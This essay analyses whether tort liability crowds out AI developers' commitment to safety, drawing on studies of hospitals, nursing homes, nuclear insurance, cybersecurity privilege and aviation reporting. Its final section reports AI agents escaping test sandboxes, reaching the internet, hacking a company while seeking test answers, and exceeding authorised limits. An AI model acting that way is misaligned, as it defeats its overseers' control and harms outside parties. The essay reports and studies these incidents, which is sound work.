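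Such records probably make people look somewhat better than they are. A newspaper may report that a man pulled a child from a river, but there is usually no record of someone who saw a child in trouble and walked on. Still, the study is evidence that many people will help a stranger without any legal threat.

A legal duty to help would not necessarily make people less willing to do so. Volokh (1999), in *Duties to Rescue and the Anticooperative Effects of Law*, argues that a duty to rescue or report could discourage cooperation, but his argument does not depend on a loss of conscience. A witness who did nothing at first might later want to help the police, but keep quiet because coming forward would mean admitting an offence.

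Rescuers also see the person in danger, know that help is needed at once, and seldom have to sacrifice an employer's money. The executives in the running example have to weigh lost sales against a tiny reduction in the probability of a catastrophe whose victims nobody can name. People who would jump into a river to save a stranger may feel little about a small change in a probability. If executives are the same, they have less moral motivation for liability to crowd out and a greater need for some other reason to be careful.

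## Evidence from regulated firms and public bodies

A natural experiment in Norway gives some reason to think that crowding out affects organisations as well as individuals. The effect could still disappear in organisations, because when a court or regulator imposes a penalty, the organisation usually pays it rather than any single employee. Its lawyers explain what the rule requires, and the executives who decide about the next test may never meet anyone it could protect.

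### Fines for blocked hospital beds

Bed-blocking occurs when patients who are well enough to leave hospital stay because no nursing home has taken them in. *Does monetary punishment crowd out pro-social motivation?* (Holmås, Kjerstad and colleagues, 2010) compares two large Norwegian hospitals, only one of which fined the municipalities that owned long-term care institutions when patients stayed too long. When the hospitals' catchment areas changed, some care providers switched hospitals. Bed-blocking fell among providers that moved to the hospital without fines and rose among those that moved to the one with fines.

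The design rules out some other explanations. The same providers dealt with both hospitals, so worse nursing homes near the fining hospital cannot alone explain the difference. The disruption of changing hospitals should have pushed both groups in the same direction. An ordinary response to price does not explain the difference either, because it was cheaper for a municipality to leave a patient in the hospital that did not charge fines.

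But a provider that changed hospitals also had to work with different ward staff and discharge routines. If the hospital without fines was simply better at working with nursing homes, bed-blocking would have fallen for every provider that joined it and risen for every provider that left. With only two hospitals, it is hard to separate the effect of the fine from their other differences. The fining hospital may have introduced fines because it already had more bed-blocking.

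If the fines did cause the delays, crowding out in organisations can be strong enough to make their behaviour worse. Under the formula for total weight on harm, this could happen only if the fine covered a smaller share of the cost of the delay than the municipalities had already been taking into account. The fine may also have weakened a motive that depended on an ongoing relationship. Nursing homes and hospitals deal with each other constantly, and a municipality that collects a patient promptly does the hospital a favour. An AI developer has no such relationship with the strangers its model might harm.

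### Promises made with and without a threat

Some American industrial plants promise regulators that they will look for and correct their own breaches of environmental law. These promises resemble an AI developer's safety policy, because outsiders cannot easily see whether the company keeps them. Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, studied plants subject to the federal Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003 to find out which ones kept their promises.

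Plants were more likely to keep their promises to police themselves when regulators closely watched them and their competitors, and when they had made those promises without an explicit threat of sanctions. Surveillance and threats thus had opposite associations with self-policing, although crowding theory would predict that both feel controlling.

Surveillance may have helped because a company that expects inspectors cannot safely make an empty promise. It may also have given the company's own environmental staff more influence, since they could tell their managers that an inspector would ask about the same problem. The result for threats is harder to interpret. Threats may have crowded out managers' own motivation, so that they saw the promise as a concession to the regulator and did the minimum. Or threats may have left motives unchanged and only drawn promises from reluctant companies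 that never intended to do much, while willing companies would have promised anyway.

Short and Toffel also found that plants with a poor compliance record were significantly less likely to keep their promises. Lasting differences between companies therefore mattered, which makes the second explanation more plausible. Short and Toffel conclude that self-regulation can draw on companies' sense of what is right but cannot replace traditional enforcement.

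Liability looks more like a threat than like surveillance, since a court examines a company only after someone has suffered harm. Unless insurers inspect developers, liability would bring the threat without the surveillance, which is the more helpful of the two. However, a general statute differs from the threats that these plants faced because it applies to every developer, including those that made their promises years earlier. Nothing in the study suggests that a later law would weaken a promise that a company had made freely. The finding is more troubling for legislators who threaten liability to extract new commitments, because companies may neglect those commitments.

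### Managers who already think an act is wrong

Damages might be unnecessary for executives who would refuse to release a dangerous model anyway. The criminologists Raymond Paternoster and Sally Simpson tested a version of this idea in 1996 by studying people's intentions to commit four types of corporate crime. For people with strong moral objections to an act, its costs and benefits were virtually irrelevant. People with weak objections were deterred by formal penalties, by informal ones such as other people's disapproval, and by features of the organisation.

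The formula predicts this even without crowding out. Damages add s(1 − w) to the total weight on harm, which is very little when w is close to 1. With an internalised share of 5 percent, liability adds only 0.005 for a manager with a weight of 0.9, but 0.045 for one with a weight of 0.1. The result is also some evidence against crowding out. If thinking about penalties had eroded strong moral objections, penalties should have mattered to these people by making them more willing to offend.

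Intentions are weaker evidence than conduct, though. Anyone can say they would refuse to break the law, and people with strong principles may overestimate how well they would keep to them when profits fall. Corporate crime is also more clearly wrong than releasing a model after three weeks of tests when the safety team wanted eleven, so a manager who firmly objects to bribery may still have no settled view about how much testing is enough.

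Penalties may also affect what managers consider wrong. Smith, Simpson and Huang (2007), in *Why Managers Fail to Do the Right Thing*, found that American managers' likelihood of engaging in misconduct depended on their ethical judgement of the act and on the consequences they expected, even without legal punishment, if others associated them with it. The threat of legal action had no direct effect, but it seemed to work indirectly by influencing both of these factors. If so, treating conscience and fear of punishment as separate misses part of the law's effect, and liability could strengthen a developer's norms through executives who never calculate expected damages. Obedience to authority influenced the same managers, so an executive's ethical judgement may have little effect if the chief executive wants the model released.

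In *The Limits of Economism in Controlling Harmful Corporate Conduct*, the sociologist John Braithwaite argues that regulating industrial hazards through economic incentives encourages moral relativism and weakens the moral force of law. He was comparing these incentives with legal rules about how companies must behave. Damages for negligence share features of both, because the company pays for the harm, but only if a court finds that it behaved badly.

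### What nursing-home directors feared

Braithwaite later tested deterrence on people who ran organisations. In the 1980s, Australian newspapers reported that nursing-home residents were lying for hours in wet sheets and had bed sores the size of a fist. The federal government responded in 1987 with 31 standards of care. Braithwaite and Makkai interviewed the directors of 410 homes soon after each home's first inspection under these standards, and reported the results in *Testing an Expected Utility Model of Corporate Deterrence* (1991).

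The researchers asked each director how likely the authorities were to discover serious breaches, how likely they were to impose each available penalty, and how bad each penalty would be. The penalties ranged from a $2,000 fine to the loss of the home's licence. Multiplying these answers gave the expected penalty for breaking the rules as the director saw it. Inspectors scored each home out of 31, and the average was 26.

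If directors behaved as economists usually assume, those who expected to lose more would have run better homes. The table shows how closely the inspectors' scores followed the directors' answers, from 0 (no relation) to 1 (a perfect relation).

| What the director expected | Correlation with the inspectors' score |
|---|---|
| Probability that the federal government would discover breaches | 0.01 |
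| Probability that the state government would discover breaches | 0.10 |
| Severity of losing all federal funding | −0.01 |
| Expected cost of all penalties together | −0.01 |

Only the probability of discovery by the state government had a statistically significant relation to compliance, and even that relation disappeared in the fullest version of the model. Braithwaite and Makkai then looked for support for the theory in eight other ways. For example, they looked separately at directors who owned their homes, at those who said they had thought about the legal consequences, and at standards that were cheap or expensive to meet. None of these analyses showed that expected penalties mattered.

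One of these checks bears directly on whether fear of penalties crowds out conscience. If it does, a director's belief in the standards should improve her conduct less when she expects heavier penalties. Homes whose directors believed in the standards scored somewhat better with inspectors, but Braithwaite and Makkai found no sign that this depended on the penalties the directors expected. Fear of penalties apparently did not weaken belief or make up for a lack of it.

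This evidence is too weak to support a firm conclusion. Some directors told the interviewers they were guessing at the probabilities, and guesses make real relationships hard to detect. Older buildings also made the standards harder to meet, so compliance did not depend only on directors' choices. Most importantly, every home faced the same federal penalties. The study compared directors who feared those penalties more with directors who feared them less, so it would not detect any change in motives that the new rules produced in all directors.

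*The Dialectics of Corporate Deterrence* (Makkai and Braithwaite, 1994), a follow-up using later inspections, found that expected penalties improved compliance among unemotional managers and worsened it among emotional ones. This suggests that the earlier average may have combined opposite reactions. Managers' feelings of guilt predicted how well their nursing homes complied afterwards. Fines in Kornhauser and colleagues' laboratory study also had opposite effects on different people, depending on their generosity rather than their emotionality.

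Braithwaite (2018) has since argued that threats can provoke defiance that often outweighs their deterrent effect. He would still keep deterrence, but would try other strategies first. Makkai and Braithwaite likewise say it would be folly to read their results as showing that regulation can work without sanctions. A nursing home director who complies to avoid feeling guilty may still need to know that the government could close the home.

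The wider literature does not settle the matter. Yeager (2016), in *The Elusive Deterrence of Corporate Crime*, thinks people should be surprised by how little researchers know about deterring corporate crime, given what it costs. Braithwaite (2016), in *In Search of Donald Campbell*, welcomes a meta-analysis that uncovered many useful studies, but notes that most of its tests have limits.

### Protection from less careful rivals

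A law can help a conscientious company by restraining its competitors, even if it doesn't change the company's own motives. In 2005 Dorothy Thornton, Neil Gunningham and Robert Kagan published a survey of 233 American firms on whether severe penalties for environmental offences frightened other companies in the same industry. Only 42 percent of respondents could identify the leading case in their industry, but 89 percent could name some enforcement action against another firm, and 63 percent said they had done something about their own compliance after hearing of one.

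Most of these firms were already complying for other reasons. Thornton and her colleagues concluded that news of a penalty reminded them to check that their existing routines worked and reassured them that they were not foolish to obey the law while others broke it. It did not usually make them more afraid of the law. This finding relies on the firms' accounts of their own motives, and few managers will tell a researcher that they obey the law only out of fear. Still, a penalty could support a norm through both the reminder and the reassurance.

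Reassurance could matter a great deal in AI, where a careful company may lose customers to a faster one. In the example of eight weeks of testing, suppose $150 million of the $200 million in lost sales would go to a rival that released first. If liability makes the rival test for just as long, the careful company sells only $50 million less than if both had released on schedule. Its executives can defend that loss to investors more easily and have less reason to fear that their principles will put them out of business.

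A company would still be tempted to skip the tests, because it could take its rival's customers by releasing its model while the rival was still testing. Reassurance therefore helps a company keep a commitment it already has but does little for a company without one.

It also depends on whether liability restrains the rival. Suppose the rival has no concern for outsiders, and that its tests would also cost $200 million and avert $800 million of expected harm. It will run them only if it expects to pay for at least a quarter of that harm. It will therefore run them to prevent an accident that it can pay for in full, but not to prevent the $20 trillion catastrophe, because a rival worth $1 trillion would pay for at most 5 percent of the harm, and a start-up worth $2 billion could pay for only 0.01 percent.

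Liability might put a company committed to safety at a disadvantage if it is richer than its rivals, because it has more to lose in court than a start-up that takes greater risks. A negligence rule reduces this problem for a company that takes reasonable care, but it would not deter a rival with few assets. The case for liability as protection against careless competitors is therefore good for accidents whose damages developers can pay, but much weaker for the catastrophes that safety missions mainly aim to prevent.

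### Insurance and peer review in nuclear power

American nuclear power shows that financial liability and a strong safety norm can coexist for decades. Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, presents the industry as a legal model for AI. Under the Price-Anderson Act, plant operators' liability is capped, and they must carry insurance for it. One insurance pool, American Nuclear Insurers, has a monopoly on this cover. It regularly sends specialised engineers to inspect plants and gives its customers the engineers' reports and recommendations.

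The industry also regulates itself through the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which inspects plants and spreads good practice among them. Commentators whom Trout cites consider it very effective. When one utility ignored its warnings, INPO took the exceptional step of sharing them with the utility's board and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and the chief executive and chief operating officer lost their jobs.

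Insurance and peer review are formally connected because utilities that belong to the industry's mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, must also join INPO. But the insurer mainly covers damage to the utilities' own plants, so the requirement is only loosely related to liability for harm to outsiders.

Trout does not say whether insurers charge a utility more when INPO rates its plants badly. If they do, utilities have kept a strong safety norm even though a poor rating raises their premiums. If they don't, INPO gets its influence from what other utilities, boards and regulators think of a plant, and the case is weaker evidence about whether people keep caring about safety once it affects what they pay.

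Trout himself attributes the success of self-regulation to peer pressure, a constant threat of government action and the industry's shared dependence on fragile public trust. The history supports him. Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957, but more than twenty years of liability and insurance did not lead utilities to create a body like INPO. They founded it in 1979 because the accident at Three Mile Island had shown that a careless operator could turn the public against every reactor in the country.

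Since 1975, the Price-Anderson scheme has required all operators to contribute when an accident at one plant costs more than that plant's insurance will cover. Each utility therefore has a financial reason to care how the others run their reactors, in addition to its concern for the industry's reputation. It is not possible to tell from the record how much each reason mattered, because both have been present for as long as INPO has existed.

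The history of the American nuclear industry counts against the stronger fears that liability crowds out commitment to safety. Utilities had been subject to a liability law, the Price-Anderson Act, for a generation when they built a demanding system of peer review, so the law had not left them unable to treat safety as a shared responsibility. It might have made them slower to do so, but that is hard to judge from a single industry when we can't observe how it would have developed without the law.

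As with the utilities, there are few leading AI developers, an accident at one could discredit the rest, and the worst accident would cost far more than the company responsible could pay. But utilities could often pass the cost of safety on to customers through regulated prices, and many had a local monopoly. They could tell one another about a dangerous fault without losing customers, whereas an AI developer that helps a rival find a fault may help it release a competing model sooner.

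### Organisations with a mission

The Australian nursing homes are a better comparison for the effect of a founding purpose than the utilities, none of which was founded to make nuclear power safe. A third of the homes were non-profits, mostly run by churches, and these complied better with the standards. After allowing for other differences between the homes, Braithwaite and Makkai estimated the non-profits' advantage at a little over one point out of 31. The difference is modest, but it suggests that a mission can affect conduct as well as publicity.

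Braithwaite and Makkai found no significant difference in how well deterrence worked in non-profit and for-profit nursing homes. Crowding out might be expected to make penalties work worse in the non-profit homes, where there was more moral motivation to lose. But deterrence hardly worked in either kind of home, so the comparison had little chance of detecting a difference. It gives no sign that mission-driven organisations are unusually prone to crowding out, though it cannot rule out a small effect.

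The comparison with AI developers has limits. A church that runs a nursing home has no investors, whereas a developer with a safety mission may need billions of dollars from people who expect a return. The directors were also trained nurses who saw their residents every day, and the standards described care that nurses already believed in. A developer's mission concerns strangers and accidents that have not happened yet, so everyday experience does less to sustain it when lawyers or investors raise other considerations.

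## Whether liability discourages looking for and reporting danger

Liability could make a developer less safe even if its employees care about outsiders as much as before. In an American lawsuit, each side can demand relevant documents from the other, a process called discovery. Suppose an engineer finds during testing that a model can help someone attack a hospital's network, and she writes a memo about it. If the company releases the model anyway and an attack follows, the memo is evidence that the company knew of the danger. Its lawyers therefore have reason to ask her to report such findings by phone, or to drop tests that are likely to produce results that could be used against the company.

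Her request for eight more weeks could also be used as evidence in court. It does the company no harm if the executives agree, but it may become the most damaging document in the case if they refuse. The executives therefore have a reason to agree, and her manager has a reason to discourage people from putting such requests in writing.

This differs from crowding out because testing becomes more expensive while the social-concern weight (w) stays the same. In the running example, with w at 0.28, the tests were worth about $253 million to the company under liability and cost $200 million in lost sales. If the test records also added $60 million to the company's expected losses in court, the total cost would be $260 million and the company would skip the tests.

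An outsider would find it hard to tell fear of creating evidence from crowding out, since either could lead to fewer tests, blander reports and more lawyers in meetings. But if courts stopped accepting test records as evidence, a company that had only feared the evidence would start testing again, while one whose staff had come to think of safety as a legal expense might not. Fear of evidence could also lead to crowding out over time. An engineer whose managers have told her for years not to write down her worries may eventually stop looking for problems.

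### Ramakrishnan's argument

Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), defends negligence law as the main form of liability for AI developers but thinks any liability can discourage them from investigating and disclosing risks. A record of careful testing may help a company show that it took reasonable care, but it may also help victims prove that the model caused their injuries and that the company knew of the danger. Such proof can expose the company to punitive damages as well as compensation.

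Liability can also discourage makers of toxic chemicals and other dangerous products from looking for risks, and bad publicity would do so even without lawsuits. But regulators often require these companies to test their products and report the results. Ramakrishnan sees no comparable system for AI, though he notes that California and New York have passed laws requiring safety protocols. He also thinks the loss of information would matter more in AI, because most of the experts work for the developers and some of the worst risks, such as systems that evade human control, are poorly understood. He thinks it would be unwise to treat developers as much more altruistic than other manufacturers, though he does not assume they are purely selfish.

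Under strict liability, a victim would no longer need to prove carelessness. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung listed it among the possible remedies for this problem in 2024, but Ramakrishnan now doubts that it would help much. Evidence of bad behaviour would still increase punitive damages, and evidence that the model caused the harm would cost the company more, because causation would be most of what the victim had to prove.

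He gives the example of a company deciding whether to publish a model's weights, the numbers that let anyone run it on their own computers. If the company keeps the weights and sells access, its logs may contain evidence that a criminal used the model, whereas if it publishes them, victims may never find out which model the criminal used. Liability therefore gives the company a reason to publish, which is the riskier choice. A court might find that choice careless, which gives the company a reason not to publish under negligence but not under strict liability.

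### Making ignorance costly

Negligence law partly corrects the problem, because failing to test can itself be negligent. For example, van der Merwe and colleagues describe a hypothetical company that releases a model without carefully evaluating how criminals might misuse it, and they consider this plausible grounds for liability.

In *Raine v. OpenAI*, a lawsuit over a suicide, both sides relied on testing in filings that Ramakrishnan cites. The plaintiffs allege that OpenAI compressed months of planned safety evaluation into a week and that its chief executive overruled staff who wanted more time. OpenAI answered that it had tested the model thoroughly, including for effects on users' mental health, and that the model had passed. The allegations are unproven, but a company with no tests to cite would have had a weaker answer. The case also shows why a manager might not want staff to request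 more time in writing, since plaintiffs could use the request as evidence.

A court can more easily blame a company for skipping a test that other developers run than for failing to investigate a danger nobody had thought of. Negligence law is therefore likely to encourage routine tests for known risks more than open-ended research into new ones. Victims also have to show that better testing would have prevented their injury, although Ramakrishnan points out that courts often relax this requirement when the carelessness is clear.

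Legislators could go further by requiring companies to investigate and document risks, or by counting such work as evidence of care, as Van der Merwe and colleagues suggest. Ramakrishnan considers extra damages against companies that fail to look for and disclose the harm they cause, or that do not hire independent investigators. After a catastrophe, directors who had not hired them could be personally liable.

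He doubts that these changes would be enough to offset the perverse incentives that liability creates. He would also require developers to investigate risks in advance and give independent parties the power to check that they do it well. This rule would help most with tests that an inspector can specify, but it could not easily require an engineer to follow up a strange result that fits no category on a form.

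### Reports that lawyers did not want written

Cybersecurity offers the closest evidence of how lawyers treat dangerous information. *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods, 2023) draws on 69 interviews with lawyers, technical investigators, insurers, regulators and others who deal with cyberattacks on companies. Many of the lawyers tried to keep investigations secret through attorney-client privilege, which protects confidential communications made to obtain legal advice, or through a related protection for material prepared for a lawsuit. Both can cover a technical firm's work if the firm is helping the lawyers.

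A 2020 ruling made these protections look unreliable. After a hacker stole the data of 100 million Capital One customers, the bank and its law firm, Debevoise & Plimpton, hired the security company Mandiant to investigate under the lawyers' direction. Mandiant wrote a report on what had failed and how to fix it. A court ordered the bank to give the report to the customers suing it, because the bank would have wanted much the same report for business reasons. The judge noted that technical staff and managers had received copies. Sharing a report more widely with people who could act on it therefore weakens a company's claim to privilege.

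Many lawyers responded by doing without written reports. None of the 23 lawyers Schwarcz and colleagues interviewed always encouraged investigators to write one, and about half said they normally told them not to. One lawyer had obtained written reports in about three-quarters of cases before the ruling, but in at most a quarter afterwards. When investigators did write a report, lawyers often edited it, and one asked for "no adjectives, no adverbs". Several particularly disliked written recommendations, because if an investigator lists nine improvements and the client makes only three, victims of a later incident can cite the other six against the client.

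This secrecy can make the company itself less secure. Investigators said that complicated advice is hard to give orally, and one mentioned having to tell a client which 7,000 internet addresses to block. They also said that the people who hear the advice may soon change jobs. Security staff also have no report to show senior managers when they ask for money. Lawyers were more willing to allow a report when the company had behaved well, so the worst failures were the least well documented.

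The interviews cannot show how common these practices are across the industry or how many later attacks they made possible. *Lessons Lost*, by Woods, Böhme and colleagues, reaches related conclusions and adds a validation workshop, but it also draws on a set of 69 expert interviews, so it is not independent confirmation. The practice has not disappeared. Debevoise's *Protecting Privilege in Cyber Incident Response* (2026) still advises companies to have lawyers hire the investigators, and warns that giving a privileged report to an insurer can forfeit the privilege.

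That warning is a reason to doubt that insurers would inspect AI developers and reward good practice. If a developer hides its failures from its insurer so that future victims won't learn of them, the insurer cannot give it much useful advice.

Schwarcz and colleagues also note that most cyberattacks never lead to a lawsuit. They suspect that some law firms overstate the danger of being sued because handling these cases is their main business. If so, legal caution can change a company's routines even when the expected damages are small, and the same might happen at an AI company.

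Most interviewees thought the risk of lawsuits did little to stop companies from testing their defences before an attack, even though courts rarely protect the results from disclosure. But some lawyers toned down alarming assessments, and one told a security firm to leave its report as a draft.

An AI developer's pre-release evaluations resemble these tests, and its incident investigations resemble the breach reports. If that comparison holds, liability would damage incident reports more than evaluations. But testing for catastrophic misuse mainly protects strangers, so a developer has less to gain from it than a company has from testing its own network to prevent an expensive attack. A smaller legal risk might therefore be enough to stop the developer from testing.

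### Hospitals that admit mistakes

The malpractice studies of patients' outcomes do not show whether doctors tell anyone about their errors. *Liability Claims and Costs Before and After Implementation* (Kachalia, Kaufman and colleagues, 2010) reports that fear of lawsuits can inhibit disclosure. A summary with the same title on PSNet, a US government patient-safety site (2011), says that doctors generally choose their words carefully when they tell patients about mistakes, largely because of this fear. Shame and the risk to a doctor's reputation could have the same effect, so removing the threat of a lawsuit would not necessarily make every doctor candid.

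Kachalia and colleagues studied a hospital system that tried being open about its errors while remaining liable for them. Until 2001, the University of Michigan Health System usually passed claims to defence lawyers. It then began to investigate each claim, admit fault when it found an error and offer compensation. When it found no error, it explained why and defended itself in court if necessary. By February 2003 it had linked this process to its patient-safety work and was also looking for injuries that nobody had yet complained about.

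| | Before the programme | After |
|---|---|---|
| New claims per month, per 100,000 patient encounters | 7.03 | 4.52 |
| Lawsuits per month, per 100,000 patient encounters | 2.13 | 0.75 |
| Median time to resolve a claim | 1.36 years | 0.95 years |
| Average cost of a lawsuit | $405,921 | $228,308 |
| Monthly liability costs per $1,000 of operating revenue | $18.91 | $7.78 |

Openness may not have caused these improvements, because malpractice claims were also falling elsewhere in Michigan in the later years of the study. A comparison with 20 insurers of doctors, described in The Hospitalist, suggests that the Michigan programme resolved claims faster and cut costs relative to its peers. A veterans' hospital in Lexington, Kentucky, also reported success with a similar programme. The Michigan figures at least show that a hospital can admit errors without a surge in claims.

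Kachalia and colleagues counted claims and costs, not how many errors staff reported or how many patients were hurt, so their results are weaker evidence about safety. It is also unclear how injured patients fared. The number who received compensation fell from about 53 a year to 32, which could mean that the hospital injured fewer people or that it paid fewer people with good claims.

The hospital generally settled claims in its own name, which gave Michigan's doctors some of the protection that AI engineers would have. But the hospital could apologise to one patient and settle one claim, whereas a developer that admits to a flaw in a widely used model may give thousands of claimants evidence against it. Some developers have published accounts of their own incidents, but describing a near miss exposes a developer to much less liability than admitting to a flaw after a disaster.

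### Pilots who report themselves

American aviation encourages people to report near misses by limiting how the regulator can punish them. In December 1974 an airliner hit a mountain near Washington after its crew descended too early. Another airline's crew had narrowly avoided the same mountain a few weeks earlier, but the warning had not reached the crew that crashed. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) soon set up a confidential reporting scheme. Since 1976 the reports have gone to NASA, which has no power to punish pilots.

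A pilot who breaks a rule can send NASA a report within ten days, and NASA removes identifying details before it shares the lesson. If the FAA learns of the breach another way, it can still record a violation, but it will not fine the pilot or suspend her licence. This immunity covers only inadvertent breaches by pilots with no violation in the previous five years, and it excludes accidents, crimes and breaches that reveal a lack of competence.

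The immunity limits punishment by the regulator but leaves victims free to sue, so they lose little. Similar immunity would not remove an AI company's main reason for silence, which is fear of the lawsuits that a report might support. An engineer who reports a near miss is more likely to fear her employer than a regulator. A comparable scheme for AI would therefore have to protect her from retaliation, and might have to give the company some protection too.

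Under Weil's proposal for punitive damages after near misses, a company that recorded how close a small accident had come to a catastrophe would be creating evidence for heavier damages against itself. Punitive damages might make companies try harder to avoid such accidents, but they might also make companies less willing to find out how serious the accidents were.

### What protection would cost victims

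Protecting safety records with a new legal privilege could encourage companies to write them, but victims often need those records to prove their case. If the privilege halved victims' chance of winning, a company's internalised share of a small accident that it would otherwise expect to pay for in full would fall from 1 to 0.5. With w at 0.28, its total weight on harm would fall from 1 to 0.64. For the $20 trillion catastrophe, the share would fall from 0.05 to 0.025, and the total weight only from about 0.32 to 0.30.

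So if privilege led to much better research into catastrophic risks, the gain could outweigh the small loss of deterrence. The case for privilege is much weaker for ordinary accidents. In practice the two kinds of risk are hard to separate, because a test of whether a model can attack computer networks may reveal a danger to both a small business and a national power grid. Companies would also have an incentive to describe routine test results as research into catastrophes.

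Schwarcz and colleagues reject a broad privilege for security work done before an attack. They found little evidence that companies need it, and they warn that it would deprive victims and regulators of information about careless companies and that companies might route ordinary computer logs through consultants to make them confidential. Schwarcz and colleagues would instead protect investigations after an attack, whether or not a lawyer leads them, and require companies to disclose specified technical evidence and analysis.

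A similar rule for AI developers might let victims obtain the test results, the model's logs and the date the company learned of the danger, but not the engineers' later analysis of what went wrong. Engineers could then write frankly about how to prevent another accident. Victims would lose a document that might have explained the company's mistakes, and some might lose their cases as a result. They would be more likely to accept the rule if an independent inspector could read the analysis and make the company act on it.

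## Safety commitments and liability at Anthropic and OpenAI

Liability can crowd out a developer's commitment to safety only if the developer has one. The best evidence of such a commitment is how a company behaved when it had little reason to fear paying for a catastrophe. Anthropic and OpenAI were roughly in that position in 2026. Negligence law already applied to them, but neither could have paid for more than a small part of the worst harms their products might cause. That year Anthropic dropped one of its main safety promises, and both companies interrupted training after their AI agents broke out of test environments.

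### What each company has promised

Both companies are public benefit corporations, which means they have pledged to balance their shareholders' interests with the public good. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (26 October 2026), the prospectus for its first public sale of shares, says its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people its conduct affects, and its stated purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes this arrangement as giving the board legal latitude. The directors may, for example, put eight weeks of testing before $200 million in sales, but they don't have to. Under Delaware law, shareholders can sue over how the directors strike this balance, but people the company harms cannot.

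Anthropic created the Long-Term Benefit Trust to ensure that some directors take the company's purpose seriously. The trustees have no financial stake in the company and elect four of its seven directors through a special share, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). On most other matters, the seven founders together hold 50.1 percent of the votes.

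The Trust's majority is less secure than it looks. HeadTopics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust* reports that the Trust elects only three directors alone. It nominates a seventh, who may have the deciding vote, but needs the consent of a committee that the founders will probably control. The newsletter thezvi concludes from the prospectus that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) describes the original design, under which a large enough majority of shareholders could change the arrangement without the trustees' consent.

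There is a case for such escape clauses. *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (2026) argues that Ben & Jerry's experiment with guardians who could override investors hurt the investors and achieved the opposite of the company's mission. But the clauses also make much of the protection for Anthropic's mission depend on seven founders. If liability led them to treat safety as a legal expense, the Trust might not be able to stop them.

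Unlike Anthropic, OpenAI is controlled by a non-profit foundation. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promises to stop competing with another safety-conscious project, and start helping it, if that project comes close to building human-level AI first. Under an October 2025 agreement with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, OpenAI's directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests, when they decide questions of safety and security.

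A director who follows that agreement cannot weigh expected damages against lost sales, because both are financial interests of the shareholders. She can consider only how dangerous the model is, so the agreement forbids the shift to financial reasoning that crowding theorists worry about. Liability could still influence the executives and lawyers who decide what information reaches her. The agreement also may not last. Fortune (2026) quotes a commentator who would not be surprised if OpenAI asked the attorneys general to modify it, should the company's structure make it hard to sell shares at a good price.

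Each company also has a safety framework, which Anthropic calls its Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI calls its Preparedness Framework. If a model crosses a defined threshold for a dangerous capability, such as helping to attack computer networks, the company commits to strengthening its safeguards before going further. These documents come closest to the policy in the running example. They are also the easiest promises to change, since each company writes its own. OpenAI's 2025 version already allowed the company to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

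### The pledge that Anthropic dropped

In its original policy, published in 2023, Anthropic pledged to pause development if its safeguards were not adequate for what its models could do. It dropped that pledge in February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

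This is the clearest evidence that a safety-mission commitment can give way while developers face little financial liability for catastrophic harm. A new liability law did not crowd out the commitment, because Anthropic faced no such law. Competition is the more likely cause. It may have led Anthropic's leaders to care less about outsiders, or they may have cared just as much but concluded that a pause would protect fewer people.

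In the running example, eight weeks of testing avert $800 million of expected harm, which a company with a social-concern weight (w) of 0.28 values at $224 million. It would therefore accept a delay that cost it $200 million. Now suppose some customers would use an equally dangerous rival model during the delay, so the tests avert only $400 million of expected harm. The company values that at $112 million and releases the model on schedule, although its concern for others has not changed.

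Anthropic's decision also affects how to judge a future liability law. The comparison so far assumes that a developer without liability would keep its old commitment, but competition may weaken that commitment anyway. If competition lowers w from 0.28 to 0.20, a law that makes the company pay for 5 percent of the harm raises the total weight on harm from 0.20 to 0.24. If the law itself causes the fall in w, the total drops from 0.28 to 0.24. Outsiders couldn't tell from the company's decisions whether liability had helped or done damage, because those decisions would be the same in both cases.

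### Pauses and a shelved model

OpenAI has also made some decisions in favour of safety. According to Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk*, OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that its agents had hacked the software company Hugging Face while looking for answers to a test. In September another agent escaped a secure testing environment and reached the internet. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models and decided not to resume training the one that had escaped. It also held back a separate model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because the model did not stay within its authorised limits as reliably as the company wanted.

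Anthropic found that its agents had broken out of a testing space that should have been isolated. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026), the company announced that it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

No liability statute required the pauses, so they are some evidence that the companies had other reasons for care. Conscience may have been one, but the incidents had already affected outsiders, including the Australian government, whose deputy prime minister called one breach "utterly unacceptable". Any company in that position would want to show regulators that it had reacted. *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026) reports that Anthropic had also received an investigative demand from the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection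 regulator. *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* (Moran, 2026) mentions a lawsuit in which advocacy groups accuse Anthropic and other developers of knowingly building models capable of catastrophic harm.

Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra may have been good business even for a company with no concern for harm to others. The model's unauthorised actions worried OpenAI's safety staff, but they would also have annoyed customers, such as a business that only wanted an agent to tidy its files. Withholding a model that obeyed its users perfectly but could help some of them commit a massacre would have been stronger evidence of a safety motive.

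The cost of the pauses is hard to judge because both companies kept selling new products while they held back some of their riskiest work. OpenAI released another model on 22 September, and Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 the same day and Claude Sonnet 5.5 six days later. Anthropic has disclosed that safety work took about 6 percent of the computing power it used for AI research in a sample week in July. That figure excludes staff time, and nobody knows what share would be adequate, so it is not enough to judge how seriously the company takes its mission.

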